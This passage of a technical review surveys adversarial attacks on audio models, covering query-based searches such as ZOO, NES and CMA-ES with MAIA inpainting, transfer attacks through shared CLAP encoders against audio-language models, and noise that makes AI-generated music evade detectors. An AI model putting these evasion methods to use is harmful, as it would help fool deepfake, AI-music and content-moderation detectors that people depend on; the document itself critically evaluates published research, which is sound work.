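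The Carlini–Wagner attack took about 13 seconds per spoken command, roughly two thousand times as long as the codec attack. This excludes the time spent training the generator, which the paper doesn't report. If training took ten hours, an attacker would need about 2,700 commands before the codec attack saved time overall. The codec attack's speedup over FAPG ranges from about 1.2-fold on urban sounds to more than twentyfold on speaker verification.

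A more serious omission is that Bhattacharya and colleagues report no listening test or automatic measure of sound quality, although they describe the attack as stealthy. The limits of 2 and 5 apply to latent values, so they don't show what a listener would hear. A generator trained to make a classifier answer "no" to a recording of "yes" could succeed by making the word sound like "no", and the success rate would count that as a hit. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (May 2026) also limits its change in a codec's latent space, but it uses audio-quality measures to compare the result with waveform attacks.

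The attack also changes the whole clip, because the codec reconstructs all of it, whereas inpainting leaves 27 or 29 seconds untouched. The generator learns from the gradients of one target model, so an attacker without that model's weights would have to train the generator on a surrogate and hope that the offsets transfer. Bhattacharya and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

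## Black-box attacks that query the classifier

An attacker without the model's weights can still submit a clip, read the scores, change the clip and submit it again. Several standard methods use these queries instead of a gradient. The number of queries these methods need depends heavily on how many values the attacker tries to change. Half a minute of music has hundreds of thousands of samples, and MAIA allows only 1,000 queries.

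### Replacing the gradient with queries

The simplest substitute for a gradient is to change one number slightly and see how the score responds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked image classifiers this way. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its slopes. With $f$ for the loss and $e_i$ for a signal that is 1 at sample $i$ and 0 everywhere else, the slope for that sample is roughly

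$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+h\,e_i)-f(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number, 0.0001 in their experiments. Each slope costs two queries.

For an untargeted attack, their loss is a version of the Carlini–Wagner loss that needs only scores:

$$f(x)=\max\Big(\log F(x)_y-\max_{i\neq y}\log F(x)_i,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

Subtracting one log score from another gives the gap between their logits, because softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction. For the blues clip, $\log 0.66-\log 0.24$ is about 1, which is the lead that a white-box attacker would see.

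The slopes are much harder to recover. Each one takes two queries, and an image for the classifier Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues instead pick values at random, in batches of 128, and update each batch as soon as they have its slopes. Audio requires even more queries. A 30-second GTZAN clip, at 22,050 samples per second, has 661,500 samples, and 1,000 queries give slopes for only 500 of them.

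Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method behind the random-noise estimate described earlier, nudges all the samples at once. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, this amounts to taking finite differences along random directions instead of along single coordinates. With $n$ pairs of queries and $d$ numbers to change, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}},$$

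where 1 means perfect agreement. For 500 pairs and a whole clip, that is 0.027. ZOO's 500 slopes, with zeros for all the other samples, agree with the true gradient about equally well.

NES works better than ZOO when there is a cap on how far each sample may move. ZOO can move only the 500 samples whose slopes it has measured. NES moves all 661,500 using poor estimates of their slopes, but slightly more of these estimates are right than wrong. If the classifier responds linearly and the slopes follow a normal distribution, one capped NES step achieves about 2.7% of what a white-box step would, against 0.08% for ZOO. Suppose the white-box step could lower blues's lead by 50. NES would then lower it by about 1.4 and ZOO by 0.04, so only NES would overturn a lead of 1. On images, Ilyas and colleagues put the saving in queries at two to three orders of magnitude.

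Liu and colleagues report the opposite order for genre classification, with ZOO succeeding 72.4% of the time and NES 65.7%. They don't describe their settings for either method, but their ZOO may have used some of the refinements in the original paper, such as searching for a small, coarse noise pattern and stretching it to full size. ZOO also penalises the total energy of the noise and has no cap per sample, so it can change a few samples by a large amount.

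### Evolving a sampling distribution

MAIA's black-box version uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, which doesn't estimate slopes. It keeps a cloud of candidate solutions and shifts the cloud towards the ones that score best. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the sampling step as

$$z_k\sim m+\sigma\,\mathcal N(0,C),\qquad k=1,\dots,\lambda .$$

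Here $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size, $C$ its shape and $\lambda$ the number of candidates per round, or generation. The attacker queries the classifier with every candidate, ranks the results, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best $\mu$ candidates:

$$m\leftarrow\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}w_i\,z_{i:\lambda}.$$

Here $z_{i:\lambda}$ is the candidate ranked $i$th. Usually $\mu$ is about half of $\lambda$, and better candidates get larger weights. The method increases $\sigma$ when successive moves point the same way, decreases it when they cancel out, and stretches $C$ along directions that have produced better candidates.

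For example, a generator might have a single latent number $z$, with blues leading jazz by $1+2z$, a formula the attacker doesn't know. The search starts with its centre at $m=0$. The first generation samples 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, and the queries return leads of 2.0, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.2. The two lowest leads come from −0.4 and −0.2, so the centre moves to their weighted average, −0.33, using weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the next generation includes a candidate 0.4 below that, its lead is about −0.47 and the label changes to jazz. This takes at most eight queries, whereas a white-box attacker would have learned the direction from one backward pass.

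Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, it works the same way whether the classifier returns logits, probabilities or some other confidence value that rises with them. It also doesn't need a differentiable generator, so GACELA's phase reconstruction, which blocks the gradient in a white-box attack, doesn't prevent this one.

### MAIA's black-box loop

The attack begins with the list of segments from the coarse-to-fine silencing. It then proceeds as follows:

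1. Take the most important segment left on the list and fill it by ordinary inpainting.
2. Sample a set of latent variables from the CMA-ES distribution.
3. Run GACELA on each one, together with the audio around the gap, to produce a set of candidate clips.
4. Query the classifier with each candidate.
5. Move the distribution towards the latent variables that gave the highest loss on the true label, and fill the gap using the updated latent variable.
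6. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2, or on to the next segment once this one has used up its iterations.

How many generations fit into 1,000 queries depends on the population. *Improving population size adapting CMA-ES algorithm on step-size blow-up* (2025) gives the default as

$$\lambda=4+\lfloor 3\ln n\rfloor ,$$

where $n$ is the number of values to search. GACELA's latent variable has 128, so $\lambda=4+14=18$. If locating the segments took 81 queries, as in the earlier example, the remaining 919 allow 51 generations. Querying the updated filling in step 5 as well, which the stopping test seems to require, makes that 48.

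Liu and colleagues don't state whether the locating queries count towards the cap, but this matters little for a 30-second clip, where the attacker gets 51 generations if they count and 55 if they don't. The paper also doesn't give the population size, which is a bigger unknown. The reference it cites for CMA-ES compares several variants designed for large problems, so 18 is only the usual default.

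With three segments on the list and an equal share for each, the attacker gets 17 generations per segment. It's unclear whether the attack keeps one segment's filling when it moves to the next. The printed formula starts each segment from the original recording, which would discard the previous filling. Suppose the best filling for the first segment lowers blues's lead by 0.6 and the best for the second lowers it by 0.5. If the effects add up, keeping both fillings overturns a lead of 1, which neither could do alone.

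The loss could also be better chosen. MAIA ranks candidates by cross-entropy on the true label, which ignores how the other labels share the remaining score. Consider two candidates:

| Candidate | Blues | Jazz | Highest other score | Cross-entropy | Lead in ZOO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

The second candidate is close to being classified as jazz, but MAIA ranks the first higher. ZOO's loss correctly ranks the second higher and requires no extra queries.

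### Why searching the latent space helps

By the formula for its quality, an NES estimate depends heavily on the number of values. CMA-ES works differently, but it also has difficulty finding a good direction from a few samples.

| What the attacker changes | Values | Cosine after 18 queries | Cosine after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole clip | 661,500 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| The samples in a half-second gap | 11,025 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
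| GACELA's latent variable | 128 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

One generation of queries in the latent space gives a better search direction than the entire query budget used on the audio samples in the gap. The attack needs fewer queries because the mask reduces the number of values to search by a factor of 60, and the latent variable reduces it by another factor of 86.

Even 128 numbers are too many for CMA-ES to adapt its covariance matrix $C$ fully within this budget. The matrix has 8,256 separate entries, and 51 generations supply only 918 candidates to learn them from. The learning rates that Hansen recommends replace about 0.04% of the matrix per generation, or about 2% over the whole attack. Learning can go faster when successive steps point in similar directions, but $C$ will probably stay close to its starting shape. In practice, the attacker samples from a roughly spherical distribution whose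 center and size change.

Random sampling may do nearly as well as CMA-ES on easy clips. If one filling in fifty changes the label, 919 random draws are practically certain to find one. The chance is 60% if one in a thousand does, and about 9% if one in ten thousand does. CMA-ES is worth using on hard clips, provided that the loss improves steadily as the search approaches a successful filling. Liu and colleagues don't compare it with random draws, so it's hard to say how much of their 77.9% success rate on genre comes from the search.

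### What the generator puts out of reach

A smaller search space can also leave out every successful attack. For example, Chen and colleagues' targeted attack on a picture of a bagel failed when it was confined to a coarse noise pattern of 32 by 32 cells in three colour channels. They then moved to a 64 by 64 pattern and used the failed attempt to decide which areas to search first. In general, they start with a coarse pattern and add detail when the loss stops improving.

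GACELA has no finer setting to switch to. *GACELA* reports that fillings differ greatly when the latent variable changes, but the test used only eight draws for each of eight piano passages, so it provides little evidence of how much the fillings would vary from a network trained on rock or reggae. An attacker whose query budget runs out can't tell whether the network is unable to produce a successful filling or the search missed one. Retraining the network for another type of music takes hours.

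The search can also leave the range on which the generator was trained, because CMA-ES samples from an unbounded normal distribution, while GACELA's uniform distribution is bounded. *Improving population size adapting CMA-ES algorithm on step-size blow-up* sets the initial $\sigma$ to half the width of the starting interval. With this setting, if the normal distribution starts at the centre of GACELA's range, about 41 of the 128 numbers in a typical first candidate fall outside that range. The attacker can clip them or start with a smaller $\sigma$, but the MAIA paper mentions neither.

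### When the classifier returns only labels

Liu and colleagues write that the feedback may be a predicted label or a confidence score. The difference matters a great deal for CMA-ES because it ranks candidates. If the classifier returns only labels and labels all 18 candidates "blues", they tie and the ranking is arbitrary. Hansen designed the method so that under random selection the centre of the search distribution has no tendency to move in any particular direction. The attack is therefore hardly better than trying random fillings, and it gets no useful feedback until a candidate changes the label, which ends the search.

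The noisy-copies method of Ilyas and colleagues could restore a ranking of the candidates, but it takes many queries. If the attacker submits 50 noisy copies of each candidate and counts how many keep the label "blues", 919 queries cover only 18 candidates, which is one generation. The method also helps only near the decision boundary, because further away the classifier labels all 50 copies "blues".

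Label-only attacks on whole inputs often start from an example of the target class. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes one that then takes a random walk towards the original, which often requires many queries. Other attacks treat the same problem as an optimisation and need far fewer. Starting from a target-class example doesn't transfer easily to attacks that can change only a fixed gap. If the target class is jazz, an attack on the whole clip can start from a jazz recording, but an attacker who may change only half a second must first find a filling that makes the classifier label the clip as jazz.

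### Searching for speech that a recogniser mishears

Speech recognition is a different task, but it has the best evidence on whether the choice of search space matters. A speech recogniser returns only a transcript, but this tells the attacker more than a genre label alone would, because a transcript can be partly correct. If the attacker wants "back", for example, getting "book" shows that the attack is closer than when it produced "table".

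*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) searches over prosody, the rhythm, pitch and loudness of speech. Its generator takes the original text, the original recording and a list of numbers that controls the prosody from moment to moment, and it keeps the speaker's overall tone of voice fixed. Because the list can vary in length, the attack first uses a genetic algorithm that inserts, deletes, mutates and recombines entries. Once a candidate is good enough, NES refines its values. The loss combines the distance between the current and desired transcripts, measured partly by how similar the words sound, with an automatic rating of speech quality.

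Across five recognisers, the attack produced the exact wrong sentence that Yu and colleagues had chosen in 84.9% of cases, with an average of 1,157 queries. An earlier noise attack needed 9,620 on a sample of 100 of the same recordings and targets. The two attacks also use different losses and search algorithms, and Yu and colleagues attribute the reduction in queries to their comparison of sounds, so the figures don't show how much searching prosody contributed. Preserving the words restricts what the attack can change, and its success rate fell when the original and target sentences had few sounds in common.

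A newer study held the search algorithm fixed. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, introduced GATAS as a way to test recognisers. It starts from a sentence of text and a text-to-speech model, StyleTTS2, which represents each speech sound, or phoneme, by 512 numbers. GATAS draws one random set of numbers with similar statistics and mixes it into the original:

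$$h'=(1-\kappa)\odot h+\kappa\odot h_{\text{noise}} .$$

The list $\kappa$ has one weight between 0 and 1 for each phoneme. A sentence with 30 phonemes has 15,360 numbers in its representation, but the search has to choose only 30 weights.

An evolutionary algorithm adjusts these weights both to change the content words in the transcript and to keep the audio close to the unaltered synthetic speech. Each generation has 100 candidates, and the search runs for at most 100 generations. It stops early if a candidate loses at least half of the content words and passes a threshold for sound quality.

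Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on 100 sentences against Whisper tiny, a small speech recogniser. Their waveform baseline used the same algorithm, goals and stopping rule, but mixed Gaussian noise into the audio itself. They also ran SMACK, adapted for untargeted attacks, and white-box projected gradient descent. Ten listeners rated ten clips per method from 1 to 5 for technical quality and for how intelligible and coherent the speech was.

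| Audio | Transcript changed | Automatic naturalness score | Technical quality | Intelligibility and coherence | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| GATAS | 98% | 4.47 | 4.81 | 3.86 | 5,067 |
| Waveform baseline | 99% | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 7,039 |
| SMACK, adapted | 100% | 2.10 | 1.31 | 1.57 | 300 |
| Projected gradient descent, white-box | 100% | 4.44 | 3.73 | 3.98 | 200 |

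The 98% figure includes any change to the transcript, which is much easier to achieve than SMACK's goal of an exact target sentence. SMACK's poor ratings here are also weak evidence about the original attack, which was designed to target a chosen sentence. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues attribute its weak performance to the loss of that target. In Yu and colleagues' own study, 168 listeners rated SMACK's speech 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for the original recordings.

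That older study also used a better listening test, in which participants wrote down what they heard. They got 4.68% of the words wrong in SMACK's speech and 2.15% in the originals. The GATAS listeners only judged whether the speech was clear and made sense. If the attack turned "light" into a clearly spoken "night", they could still give it the top score, and the recogniser would be correct to transcribe it as "night". Some of the 98% may be correct transcripts of altered words.

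Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that "representation and perceptual alignment are more critical than access to model internals". The part about representation is well supported. With the same search algorithm, moving from the waveform to the phoneme representation raised the technical rating from 1.24 to 4.81. The waveform baseline is rather crude, since it can only fade the speech into hiss, but the difference is very large.

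The evidence for the comparison with access is weaker. Projected gradient descent also changes the waveform, and it reached 3.73 on technical quality and almost the same automatic score as GATAS with about 4% of the queries. So gradients made up for most of what the waveform search lacked. Projected gradient descent also had no early stopping and may have added more noise than it needed. A fairer test of the claim would use gradients to choose GATAS's phoneme weights, but the study doesn't include one.

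For music, an equivalent of the waveform baseline would run CMA-ES on the samples inside MAIA's gap, with the same segments and 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues compare MAIA only with ZOO and NES, so the mask, the generator and the search algorithm may all contribute to its lead. GACELA's latent numbers may be harder to search than GATAS's weights, because each weight controls one known phoneme, while a single latent number could affect notes anywhere in the gap.

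## Black-box attacks that never query the target

An attack computed on a surrogate model transfers if it also fools the target. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so any white-box method can produce the attack. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner left open whether adversarial audio transfers between models. Results since then vary widely and depend heavily on how closely the surrogate and target are related.

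### When an attack carries over

Suppose the attacker adds noise of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the surrogate's gradient $g_s$. If the target, with gradient $g_t$, responds roughly linearly to such a small change, its output moves by

$$\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|\,\cos(g_s,g_t).$$

An attack computed on a surrogate has the white-box effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. If a white-box attack could lower blues's lead over jazz by 8, an attack using a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would lower it by 0.8, which isn't quite enough to overturn the lead of 1 in our blues clip.

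Using several surrogates can help. Suppose each model's gradient has a part of length 1 that all the models share and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is specific to that model. Any two models' gradients then have a cosine of 0.1. Averaging the gradients of four surrogates keeps the shared part and halves the specific part, which raises the cosine with the target's gradient to about 0.18. The lead falls by 1.4 and the label changes to jazz. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) gets a similar benefit from a single model through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

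Averaging across surrogate models removes only what differs between them. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which attacks detectors of synthetic singing, reports that attacks built on two sizes of the same speech model succeeded only 57.10% of the time against a different architecture. The best pair combined models with different training objectives, and adding a third model helped little.

Very quiet adversarial noise may not transfer even between closely related models. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found no transfer between three versions of Demucs, a network that cleans up speech. Attacking two versions together made the third one's output somewhat worse, but the speech stayed intelligible.

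### CLAP, an encoder that many systems share

Many audio systems are built from the same few public encoders, so an attacker may be able to download part of the target, or an earlier version of that part. The most widely reused family is CLAP, short for contrastive language-audio pretraining. *CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) trained an audio encoder and a text encoder together on 128,010 captioned recordings. Training moves each recording's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

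The result is a classifier that needs no labelled training examples. The user writes a phrase for each label, such as "This is a sound of a siren", and the model computes the cosine similarity between the recording's embedding and each phrase's embedding. It multiplies these similarities by a scaling factor $\tau$ and applies a softmax to get scores. At $\tau=20$, similarities of 0.5 for "gunshot" and 0.4 for "hammer" give "gunshot" about seven times the score of "hammer". An attacker who wants "hammer" to score higher has to move the recording's embedding only slightly.

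Developers also use the audio encoder without the text encoder. They can freeze it and train a small network on its output, or keep training it on their own data. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) lists classification, text-to-audio generation, source separation and the filtering of training data among CLAP's uses. Later versions of CLAP were trained on more data, with 633,526 audio-text pairs for LAION-CLAP and 4.6 million for Microsoft's 2023 model. Few developers would want to repeat that training when they can download the trained model.

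### Generating a different gunshot

In November 2026, Torp and colleagues published an attack for someone who merely suspects that the target depends on CLAP somewhere. Their surrogates are four public checkpoints, two from Microsoft and two from LAION, with equal weight. To get a gunshot classified as a hammer, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune Stable Audio Open, a public diffusion model, on recordings of gunshots, so that it produces new ones.
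2. Generate a gunshot, and at each denoising step guide it with the gradient of

$$J(x)=\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\log p_m(\text{hammer}\,|\,x),$$

where $p_m$ is the score from surrogate $m$.

3. Repeat until there are ten candidates.
4. Score each candidate with two audio models from outside the CLAP family, OpenBEATs and AudioMAE++. Discard it unless at least one of them is 90% confident that it is a gunshot.
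5. Submit the remaining candidate that scores best on the four surrogates.

The noise baseline uses the same surrogates. It runs projected gradient descent with dropout for 1,000 steps to push the recording's embedding away from its source and towards the average embedding of the target class. No sample may change by more than 0.0025, which puts the noise 28 to 32 dB below the recording.

The two attacks perform about equally well on the surrogates. On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds in 50 classes, the noise attack produces the chosen label 87.7% of the time on average and the generative attack 85.8%. On UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes, both average about 81%.

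The unseen systems are audio-language models, which give text answers to questions about a recording. Audio Flamingo 1 contains a frozen public CLAP encoder, while Pengi's developers continued to train theirs. Audio Flamingo 2 has its own encoder, AF-CLAP, which shares no weights with the surrogates.

| Target and test set | Untargeted, noise | Untargeted, generation | Targeted, noise | Targeted, generation |
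|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1, ESC-50 | 71.2% | 88.0% | 26.5% | 45.4% |
| Pengi, ESC-50 | 49.8% | 86.2% | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2, ESC-50 | 18.3% | 69.2% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 1, UrbanSound8K | 54.9% | 73.3% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Pengi, UrbanSound8K | 50.5% | 71.9% | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2, UrbanSound8K | 19.1% | 60.9% | 13.1% | 31.1% |

Generation outperforms noise in every row, and its lead in untargeted attacks is largest on Audio Flamingo 2. Producing a chosen label is much harder, and generation succeeds less than 10% of the time on Audio Flamingo 2 with ESC-50. This is still better than chance, since wrong answers spread evenly over the other 49 labels would hit the target about 1.9% of the time.

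Shared weights don't fully explain where noise works. The captioning systems EnCLAP and ClapCap both contain a frozen copy of one of the surrogates. Torp and colleagues used an automatic score to measure how closely the captions matched the meaning of the attacker's chosen caption. On the AudioCaps collection, noise and generation scored about the same against EnCLAP (0.610 and 0.620). Against ClapCap, noise scored only 0.214, barely above the 0.189 for unaltered audio, while generation scored 0.375. Torp and colleagues don't explain the difference.

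AF-CLAP is also similar to LAION-CLAP, although the two share no weights. Ghosh, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Flamingo 2*, trained AF-CLAP with a modified version of CLAP's contrastive loss on more than 8 million audio-text pairs from open datasets. Its audio encoder is a large HTSAT, the same type of network as in LAION-CLAP. The experiment therefore shows transfer to a separately trained but similar model, which may be weak evidence of transfer to encoders built on other principles.

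### What the 69.2% counts

The untargeted rates include only clips whose unattacked version the model classified correctly. The unattacked version is the original recording for noise attacks and a clip generated from the same random seed without CLAP guidance for generation attacks. Audio Flamingo 2 recognised 49.3% of the real ESC-50 recordings but only 18.0% of the unguided clips, so the 69.2% rate covers fewer than a fifth of the sounds.

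The test may use very few separate sounds. For all seven models, accuracy on the unguided clips is always a multiple of 2% for ESC-50 and of 10% for UrbanSound8K. This suggests one unguided clip per class, or 50 and ten in total. If so, the 69.2% comes from nine original sounds and the 60.9% from five, each steered towards several targets.

Plain accuracy avoids the problem of the different starting groups:

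| Test set and attack on Audio Flamingo 2 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, noise | 49.3% | 41.0% | 8.3 points |
| ESC-50, generation | 18.0% | 8.0% | 10.0 points |
| UrbanSound8K, noise | 39.9% | 32.6% | 7.3 points |
| UrbanSound8K, generation | 50.0% | 22.2% | 27.8 points |

On ESC-50, the two attacks lower accuracy by nearly the same amount. Most of the difference between 69.2% and 18.3% arises because one drop is divided by a much smaller starting accuracy. The advantage on UrbanSound8K is large by either measure, though it may be based on only ten unguided sounds.

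The retrieval results are better evidence for generation. In one test, the attacker tries to get their audio into the top ten results of an ordinary text search. Torp and colleagues gave each of 100 AudioCaps recordings ten targets. When the search used AF-CLAP, the generated audio reached the top ten in 52.0% of trials, against 6.1% for noise. These rates count every trial, so they don't depend on which clips the model recognised beforehand. On a second collection, Clotho, the rates were only 8.9% and 0.4%.

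### A new recording in place of the old one

The two attacks also solve different problems. Generation replaces the recording that noise would preserve, so it would be useless to someone who wanted to get a specific song past a copyright system.

The generator also gets ten attempts, and the attacker keeps the best. A fairer comparison would let the noise attacker add noise to ten real gunshots and keep whichever scored best on the surrogates. Torp and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They suspect that generation transfers further because it can search a much larger range of sounds, but say they haven't tested this explanation.

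*FoeGlass* (2026) also found that generated audio can transfer between detectors. It made synthetic speech that fooled one deepfake detector and tested it on others. In almost all cases, this speech fooled the other detectors more often than synthetic speech made without knowledge of any detector did.

All of this assumes that the generated gunshot still sounds like a gunshot. The filter in step 4 is rather permissive, because a clip passes if either judge approves it. On real recordings, the judges are right about 90% of the time for ESC-50 and 85% for UrbanSound8K. Suppose a clip that now sounds like a hammer has a 5% chance of getting past each judge, independently. It then has a 9.75% chance of passing the filter. If all ten candidates sound like hammers, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Requiring both judges to agree would cut this to 2.5%. Step 5 makes the problem worse,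 because a clip that really sounds like a hammer will probably score very well as a hammer on the surrogates.

A listening test would settle the matter, but Torp and colleagues leave that to future work. The earlier image attack that inspired theirs used human judges. The surrogates misclassified 26% to 40% of the unguided ESC-50 clips, compared with 7% to 16% of the real recordings, so the generator may often fail to produce a sound of the intended class even without guidance. Torp and colleagues don't say whether the unguided clips had to pass the filter.

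### Further training, compression and playback

The attack can still work after a developer trains a public encoder further. Torp and colleagues trained five copies of one LAION checkpoint for 20 epochs on AudioCaps, and the generated clips' targeted success rate fell only from 86.4% to 82.1%. The training was gentle, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same contrastive objective as before. Pengi is a harder case, and the targeted success rate against it on ESC-50 was 31.8%.

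In speech recognition, noise transfers to fine-tuned models far better than it did to Pengi. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed noise on public models such as Whisper and applied it to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which they never queried. They kept the noise at least 27 dB below the speech, and the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. This attack only has to make the transcript wrong, whereas the targeted attacks on Pengi have to produce one particular wrong label.

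Generated clips also remain largely effective when the audio is degraded. Torp and colleagues resampled theirs to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz. Targeted success on LAION-CLAP was still about 74% on both test sets, compared with 86.4% and 78.9% for the intact files. Noise attacks lost more success under resampling, MP3 compression, low-pass filtering and added hiss. But LAION-CLAP is one of the surrogates, so these tests show that the attack survives processing and don't measure transfer.

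The playback test includes an unseen system, Audio Flamingo 2. Torp and colleagues played the clips through a small studio speaker, on a busy Hollywood street and inside a parked car, and recorded them with an iPhone 18 inches away. Audio Flamingo 2 gave the generated clips the chosen label 18% to 19% of the time, compared with 1.25% to 11.8% for the noise attack. If the first range covers both test sets, it is hard to reconcile with the digital results, where the generated ESC-50 clips succeeded only 8.2% of the time. Playback through a speaker shouldn't more than double an attack's success, and the paper doesn't comment on the discrepancy.

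### Noise between detectors of AI-generated music

Fewer transfer tests have been published on music. In the benchmark *MUSEBENCH* (October 2026), Liu, Meerza and colleagues tested detectors that classify a track as human or AI-generated. To make AI-generated tracks pass as human, they computed noise on two surrogates that read the raw waveform, M5 and RawNet2, then tried it on other detectors. The attack took ten steps, each using the gradient of one surrogate chosen at random, with the noise capped at 0.005 per sample.

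The table shows the share of AI-generated tracks that each detector missed. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.025, which made it at least 14 dB louder than the adversarial noise.

| Detector | Input | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 (surrogate) | Waveform | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| RawNet2 (surrogate) | Waveform | 3.7% | 88.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 0.4% | 11.7% |
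| ResNet18 | Spectrogram | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Spectrogram | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| SpecTTTra | Spectrogram | 0.9% | 10.7% |

Liu, Meerza and colleagues chose waveform models as surrogates, hoping the noise would transfer to models that take other kinds of input. It mostly didn't, but it did more damage than much louder random noise, so the attack transferred slightly. Adding a spectrogram model to the surrogates or running more than ten steps might change the result considerably.

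One commercial detector, Ircam Amplify, missed 79.4% of the adversarial tracks. It also missed 28.9% of unaltered tracks and 46.2% of those with random noise, so general fragility accounts for part of the misses. Its design isn't public, so it's unknown whether it resembles the surrogates.

### Inpainted segments

Nobody appears to have tested whether segment-level inpainting attacks transfer to other models. In the MAIA experiments, Liu and colleagues optimise every attack on the model they are trying to fool and never test the result on a second one. Torp and colleagues replace the whole recording, and they exclude music-specific models from their claims.

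Inpainting may well transfer less easily than whole-clip generation, because the attacker would have to choose the segment on the surrogate, and the target may depend on a different one. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) used FreqReX, the frequency-search tool described earlier, to find sets of frequencies in a sound that are enough for one model to reach its answer. These sets were enough for another model only about 35% of the time. That figure may not hold for stretches of time. If it does, the half-second that matters most to the surrogate will often not be the one the target depends on.

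CLAP's text prompts would also be a poor guide for genre. Given only the names of GTZAN's ten genres, the original model classified 25.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Elizalde and colleagues reached 91.3% by training a classifier on GTZAN, starting from the CLAP encoder. An attacker could train a classifier the same way and use it as the surrogate.

As an easy first test, researchers could run MAIA on one genre classifier, submit the finished clips to a second classifier with a different architecture, and compare its errors with those on clips whose gaps the generator had filled at random. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether the attack had transferred or whether any filling from the same generator would cause the same errors.

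## How much white-box access gains in the published results

Liu and colleagues used the inpainting attack MAIA on the same two music systems with full access to the weights and with queries alone. This appears to be the only published comparison of white-box and black-box access for an inpainting attack. They report that white-box access raised MAIA's success rate by 13 to 16 percentage points, while inpainting added only 4 to 6 points over the best noise attack with the same access. But the success rates don't agree with the accuracies reported beside them, and the white-box and black-box versions of MAIA differ in much more than access.

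### Six attacks on two systems

The cover-song experiments attacked CoverHunter on recordings from the test set of SHS100K, a collection of songs in several versions. The genre experiments attacked IDS-NMR, the adapted Audio Spectrogram Transformer of Hung and colleagues, on clips from GTZAN. The experiments compared MAIA with four noise attacks: PGD and Carlini–Wagner with white-box access, and NES and ZOO with queries. All attacks were untargeted, with at most ten iterations for the white-box attacks and at most 1,000 queries for the black-box attacks.

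CoverHunter ranks the recordings in a collection by how closely they match a query, so its score is mean average precision (mAP) instead of accuracy. For example, a collection might have two covers of the queried song, which CoverHunter ranks first and fourth. Covers make up 100% of the list down to the first cover and 50% down to the second, so the average precision for this query is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of this value over all queries.

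| Attack | Cover songs: success | Cover songs: mAP after | Genre: success | Genre: accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.845 | – | 82.8% |
| PGD, white-box | 82.1% | 0.619 | 84.6% | 55.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 88.5% | 0.560 | 89.1% | 51.2% |
| MAIA, white-box | 92.8% | 0.488 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| NES, black-box | 70.2% | 0.682 | 65.7% | 70.4% |
| ZOO, black-box | 74.9% | 0.639 | 72.4% | 65.4% |
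| MAIA, black-box | 80.1% | 0.594 | 77.9% | 60.1% |

Subtracting one row from another gives the gain from each change:

| Change | Success, cover songs | Success, genre | Extra fall in mAP | Extra fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box MAIA to white-box MAIA | 12.7 points | 15.6 points | 0.106 | 13.5 points |
| NES to PGD | 11.9 points | 18.9 points | 0.063 | 15.3 points |
| ZOO to Carlini–Wagner | 13.6 points | 16.7 points | 0.079 | 14.2 points |
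| Carlini–Wagner to white-box MAIA | 4.3 points | 4.4 points | 0.072 | 4.6 points |
| ZOO to black-box MAIA | 5.2 points | 5.5 points | 0.045 | 5.3 points |

For genre classification, white-box access improves the attack about three times as much as inpainting does, by either measure. For cover songs, the ratio is similar for success rates, but the mAP figures are much closer together. Black-box MAIA lowers mAP more than white-box PGD does, although its success rate is lower.

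These results seem to contradict Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, who concluded from their speech attacks that representation matters more than access. But nearly all of those attacks succeeded, and they differed mainly in how they sounded. The comparison also leaves out attackers who can't query the target at all, such as those Torp and colleagues consider.

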